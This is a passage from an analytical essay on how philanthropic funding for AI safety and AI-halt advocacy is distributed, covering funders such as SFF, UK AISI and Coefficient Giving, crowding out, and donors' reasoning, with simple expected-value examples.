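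It also matters at which stage a funder rejects an applicant. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, which funds research outside the AI companies. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and announced 60 grants. About seven in eight applicants were therefore rejected at the first stage, while most of those who reached the second, where assessors read their full proposals, received grants.

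In theory, a refusal from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) should carry more weight. Its recommenders received more than 200 applications in 2026, and it lists about 115 awards from that round. If they funded 70% of the good applications and 30% of the poor ones, a refusal would lower Dana's estimate that a project is good from 50% to 30%. But an award isn't always much of an endorsement, since several were for $5,000 or less.

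The recommenders also had very little time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, wrote that SFF expects each of them to spend 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. He has always spent more, sometimes several times more, and still felt he had too little time. He said nobody could keep track of that many applications and that the process was clearly breaking down. He had been a recommender four times and remained positive about it overall.

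SFF seems to have refused to fund PauseAI US, or at least disappointed it. The group's fundraising page on Manifund included the undated line "SFF main round did us dirty!" If this refers to the round in which SFF gave PauseAI Global about $1.5 million, the recommenders probably had doubts about PauseAI US itself. If it refers to an earlier round, before SFF had funded any PauseAI group, they may have doubted the whole approach.

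Most applicants never learn why they were refused. A donor who turns down every protest group to avoid angry messages will refuse good and poor ones equally often, so the refusal should not change Dana's opinion of the group. But if a funder refuses because it thinks protests damage the credibility of other safety advocates, Dana should take that into account, because it is a claim about the effects of protests.

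Several refusals can be little more evidence than one. If three funders judged Dana's work independently, and she gave each the same odds as the first, their refusals would lower the chance that it is good to 23%. If the second and third relied on the first one's opinion, the chance would stay at 40%. Mowshowitz thinks that large organizations that distribute other people's money tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to give their refusals less weight than independent ones.

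### The money behind each bet

Company safety staff don't need philanthropic funding because their employers pay them out of revenue and investment. Dana's 90% is therefore plausible as long as the company keeps its safety team.

Grants for safety work outside the companies are growing quickly. Rough estimates for the main funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. The bulletin projects that Coefficient Giving's AI spending will rise from $400 million to $1 billion, which would be half of the $2 billion that Smith reports the organization is on track to give away this year. It also projects increases from $60 million to $350 million for Longview and from nothing to $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. None of these three is among the documented donors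 to halt groups. SFF is, and the bulletin projected that its giving would shrink slightly to $30 million. SFF has since recommended more than twice that in its Main Round, but this would still be only about 3.5% of the expected 2026 total.

This growth can draw people away from a halt even if nobody cuts a halt group's budget. Suppose Dana could also do alignment research at a nonprofit, which she values at 1.5. With a 60% chance of steady funding, the research has an expected value of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for halt work with a 55% chance. If new grants raise the research chance to 90%, its expected value rises to 1.35 and she drops the halt work, even though the prospects for that work haven't changed.

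| Bet | Who pays | Known money |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work inside AI companies | The companies | Up to millions of dollars a year for some individuals |
| Alignment research outside them | Coefficient Giving, UK AISI and others | $157 million from Coefficient Giving's technical team in 2025; £27 million for the Alignment Project |
| Human intelligence enhancement | Mainly Tallinn, through SFF | $2 million to $4 million planned for 2026 |
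| Halt advocacy | Moskovitz, Tallinn, an anonymous donor and others | About $18 million since December 2025 |

Part of the money for outside research also comes from the companies. OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million.

Enhancement has the fewest known funders, and Good Ventures reportedly left gene editing in 2024. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a separate round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which covers technical research and philosophical work on how people should use the results. The fund accepted applications until 8 July and expected to announce awards by the end of November, but none has yet appeared on its list. Tallinn funds the round, so two of the pessimist's three bets depend heavily on him.

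Earlier awards are harder to classify. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio but listed the purpose only as general support, so this may not have been an enhancement grant. In the 2026 Main Round it recommended about $2.1 million for two life-extension groups, with most of the money coming from Moskovitz. A pessimist wants enhancement to produce people better able to solve alignment, and longer lives would not obviously do that.

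SFF's reason for the round also differs from the pessimist's. It argues that smarter humans could keep pace with AI economically and ecologically and so avoid being replaced, which would take very fast progress in biology. The pessimist's case for enhancement depends on a delay in AI development. Suppose enhancement is worth 6 if researchers get several decades and nothing otherwise. With a 10% chance of such a delay, enhancement's *v* is 0.6, and Dana should prefer the company job even if the enhancement money is certain. With a 30% chance, *v* is 1.8. So a donor who funds enhancement on the pessimist's grounds is relying on somebody else to win a halt.

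The $18 million for halt advocacy makes some halt jobs fairly secure. MIRI's reserves would cover a little over three years at its 2026 budget, so someone it hires might reasonably put *s* at 90%. Using Dana's estimate of halt work, the MIRI job then comes to about 1.58, more than the company job. But MIRI has a small staff, and a volunteer hoping to turn a local PauseAI chapter into a paid job faces odds closer to the 30% in the example. For a pessimist who expects superhuman AI within three years, *s* needs to cover only those years, so MIRI's reserves look even better.

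### Giving to what large funders avoid

Individual donors are often advised to look for good work that the largest funder won't pay for. Todd (2025) gave a version of this advice in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, drawing on his experience as a recommender in SFF's 2024 round. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, and noted that it had stopped funding several kinds of work, such as many Republican-leaning think tanks. Groups in those categories competed for the little money left, and Todd estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. If so, an extra dollar to the best group that just missed out in those categories would do 1.5 to 3 times as much good as a dollar to a group that just missed out elsewhere.

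He also argued that Open Philanthropy had limited staff and could easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000. Many groups that Good Ventures funded got about 80% of their money from it, so he thought a second donor would make them less dependent. Open Philanthropy agreed with much of this. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, it urged new donors to support areas that Good Ventures was not well placed to fund, and claimed that the opportunities it recommended to outside donors typically had a two- to fivefold advantage. Open Philanthropy had an interest in making this claim because it was looking for new donors to advise.

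Longview runs a pooled fund with more than 2,000 individual donors, and says their support can help some organizations show that they are independent of major funders and industry. One large donor can't provide that evidence, which could be more useful to a group campaigning for a halt than to most others. *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety* argues that small sums now may move much larger sums later, partly because they bring people into the field.

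Large funders may, however, have avoided a group for good reason. They see more applications than any individual does, and they sometimes hear about a group's problems in confidence. The former Center for AI Policy employee partly came to believe this about his own group.

Todd's estimate shows how much doubt the argument can survive. Suppose an avoided group looks *R* times as good as the alternative, but there is a probability *q* that the funders are right and it would achieve nothing. The donor should still choose it if

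(1 − *q*) × *R* > 1.

*q* has to be below one-third when *R* = 1.5, and below two-thirds when *R* = 3. These limits fall to one-fifth and one-half if, when the funders are right, the group would do as much harm as the alternative would do good. The stricter limits are the relevant ones for halt advocacy, because the main published objection to it is that a bad pause could make things worse.

Harmful projects are also more likely to get funded when many donors decide separately. If 20 donors look at a bad idea and each has a 10% chance of wrongly liking it, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will fund it. A donor who finds that everyone else has passed should therefore wonder whether they are simply the most optimistic. Large regranting organizations similarly worry that the applicants who reach them are the ones everyone else rejected. Mowshowitz thinks this fear makes them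 too conservative.

Both arguments apply better to some reasons for avoiding a group than to others. When Good Ventures stopped funding whole categories in 2024, its stated reasons were mostly about its leaders' limited conviction, time and energy, and another donor may have more of these. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of whether a group in one of those categories was any good.

### One donor's reasons for supporting a ban

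In November 2025 an individual donor published a long explanation of a plan to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. The donor wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, and puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. That estimate is less pessimistic than MIRI's, and the donor regretted that nobody had made a proper case for a halt aimed at people with moderate estimates.

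The donor thinks misaligned AI is the largest threat to humanity's survival and that policy and advocacy get far less money than technical research. The donor also argues that nobody knows how to write safety rules that would prevent extinction, so the safest course is not to build superintelligence until somebody does. The donor still sees value in weaker rules, because whistleblower protection brings dangerous behaviour to light and tracking computing power would make a later shutdown easier.

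The donor doesn't expect a halt campaign, moderate regulation, or alignment research to succeed, and calls a halt campaign a bad plan that is less bad than the others. The donor prefers it mainly because the alternatives seem worse than most people think, and partly because a halt seems less hopeless. The donor admitted having no strong argument for this ranking. In Dana's terms, the donor thinks every *v* is low, but highest for halt work.

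The donor chose PauseAI US partly because of evidence about protests. A review of the best studies in April 2025 had persuaded the donor that peaceful demonstrations have a positive effect, though those studies covered nationwide protests and the donor was less sure about small ones. PauseAI US also ran letter-writing campaigns, including one in May 2025 against a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. The donor knew of no other group doing this and thought it might be PauseAI US's most important work. Finally, the group was small and had no support from grantmakers. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute gave it $200,000, but there is no sign that the donor's example influenced the grant.

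The donor looked for grantmakers to defer to, thinking they might know better, but trusted none of them enough. SFF came closest, but it doesn't advise individuals beyond publishing a list of groups that could use more money. So the donor reviewed the organizations personally, despite claiming no qualifications for the task. PauseAI later broke with PauseAI US's leadership over attacks on people's character. A professional grantmaker might have been warier of the same behaviour in 2025, or might have been put off by the demand for a pause and never reviewed the group.

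The donor also compared AI safety with work to ensure that advanced AI treats animals well. If there is a 20% chance that AI aligned with humans would be bad for animals, and the animal work gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety, then an extra dollar might do more good if spent on the animal work. This assumes that the good done by an extra dollar falls in proportion to how much money a cause already has. The donor still gave to halt advocacy, because the particular advocacy they favoured was perhaps even more neglected, and because a halt would also give the animal work more time.

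The same calculation applies to halt groups, whose documented gifts since December 2025 come to about 1% of the $1.8 billion that *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected the main funders to give in 2026. Whether that small share looks like an opportunity depends on what share a donor already thinks the groups should get. A donor who thinks they should get 10% would conclude that an extra dollar does roughly ten times as much good there as elsewhere in the field, while one who thinks they should get 1% would conclude that they already have about the right amount.

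Another individual donor, Greg Colbourn, reported in *Greg Colbourn's Shortform* that he had given $180,000 to PauseAI US and PauseAI Global. He thought such efforts were almost the only way anyone would survive the next five to ten years. Someone who believes that has no reason to compare bets, because *v* is close to zero for every other bet.

### Crowding out

A gift to a halt group adds less than its face value if another funder then gives the group less. Suppose that for each dollar a small donor gives, a large funder withdraws a fraction *c* and spends it on something else. If the donor values a dollar to the halt group at *h* and a dollar to the funder's other projects at *o*, the gift is worth

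(1 − *c*) × *h* + *c* × *o*.

With *h* = 3, *o* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, a dollar is worth 2. It is worth only 1.5 to a donor who thinks the funder's other projects are useless. Nobody appears to have measured *c* for AI safety donors, but it should be close to zero for a group that no large funder supports, which strengthens the case for giving to such groups. PauseAI Global was in that position until 2026. Now that SFF funds it, a donor has to consider whether a gift will reduce SFF's next award, because extra money counts for less in the S-process when an applicant already has plenty.

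*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a new platform, based on the S-process, that openly splits a project's cost among the donors who want to fund it, in proportion to their budgets. If Tallinn brings $10 million and a halt supporter brings $100,000, and both want a group to receive $1 million, the supporter pays about $9,900 and keeps about $90,100 for other projects. If the supporter had instead given the whole $100,000 beforehand and Tallinn had topped the group up to $1 million, Tallinn would have given $100,000 less than he would have alone, and the group would still have received $1 million.

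The platform also suits halt groups in other ways. It accepts 501(c)(4)s, no donor can block another's grant, and its first evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others gave $10 million. Others had already tentatively pledged more than $14 million, so one more donor would not have released any of his money. Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations by about 23 October 2026.

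Large funders can also discourage smaller donors without changing their own grants. When Colbourn announced his gift, someone who disagreed with him about PauseAI praised him for acting on his beliefs and wondered why effective altruists had mostly stopped making donations of that size. Another participant suggested that six-figure gifts now looked tiny beside Open Philanthropy's. A donor who feels that way may stop giving altogether, even to causes that Open Philanthropy doesn't fund and where a six-figure gift could pay for most of a year's work.

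A small donor may also leave a group for large donors to fund. The donor who later planned the $40,000 gift had commented on Manifund that the Center for AI Policy was one of the few policy groups with a concrete plan to prevent extinction. But the donor had a limited budget, so they gave the center nothing and encouraged foundations to support it instead. The foundations didn't give enough, and the center closed in 2025.
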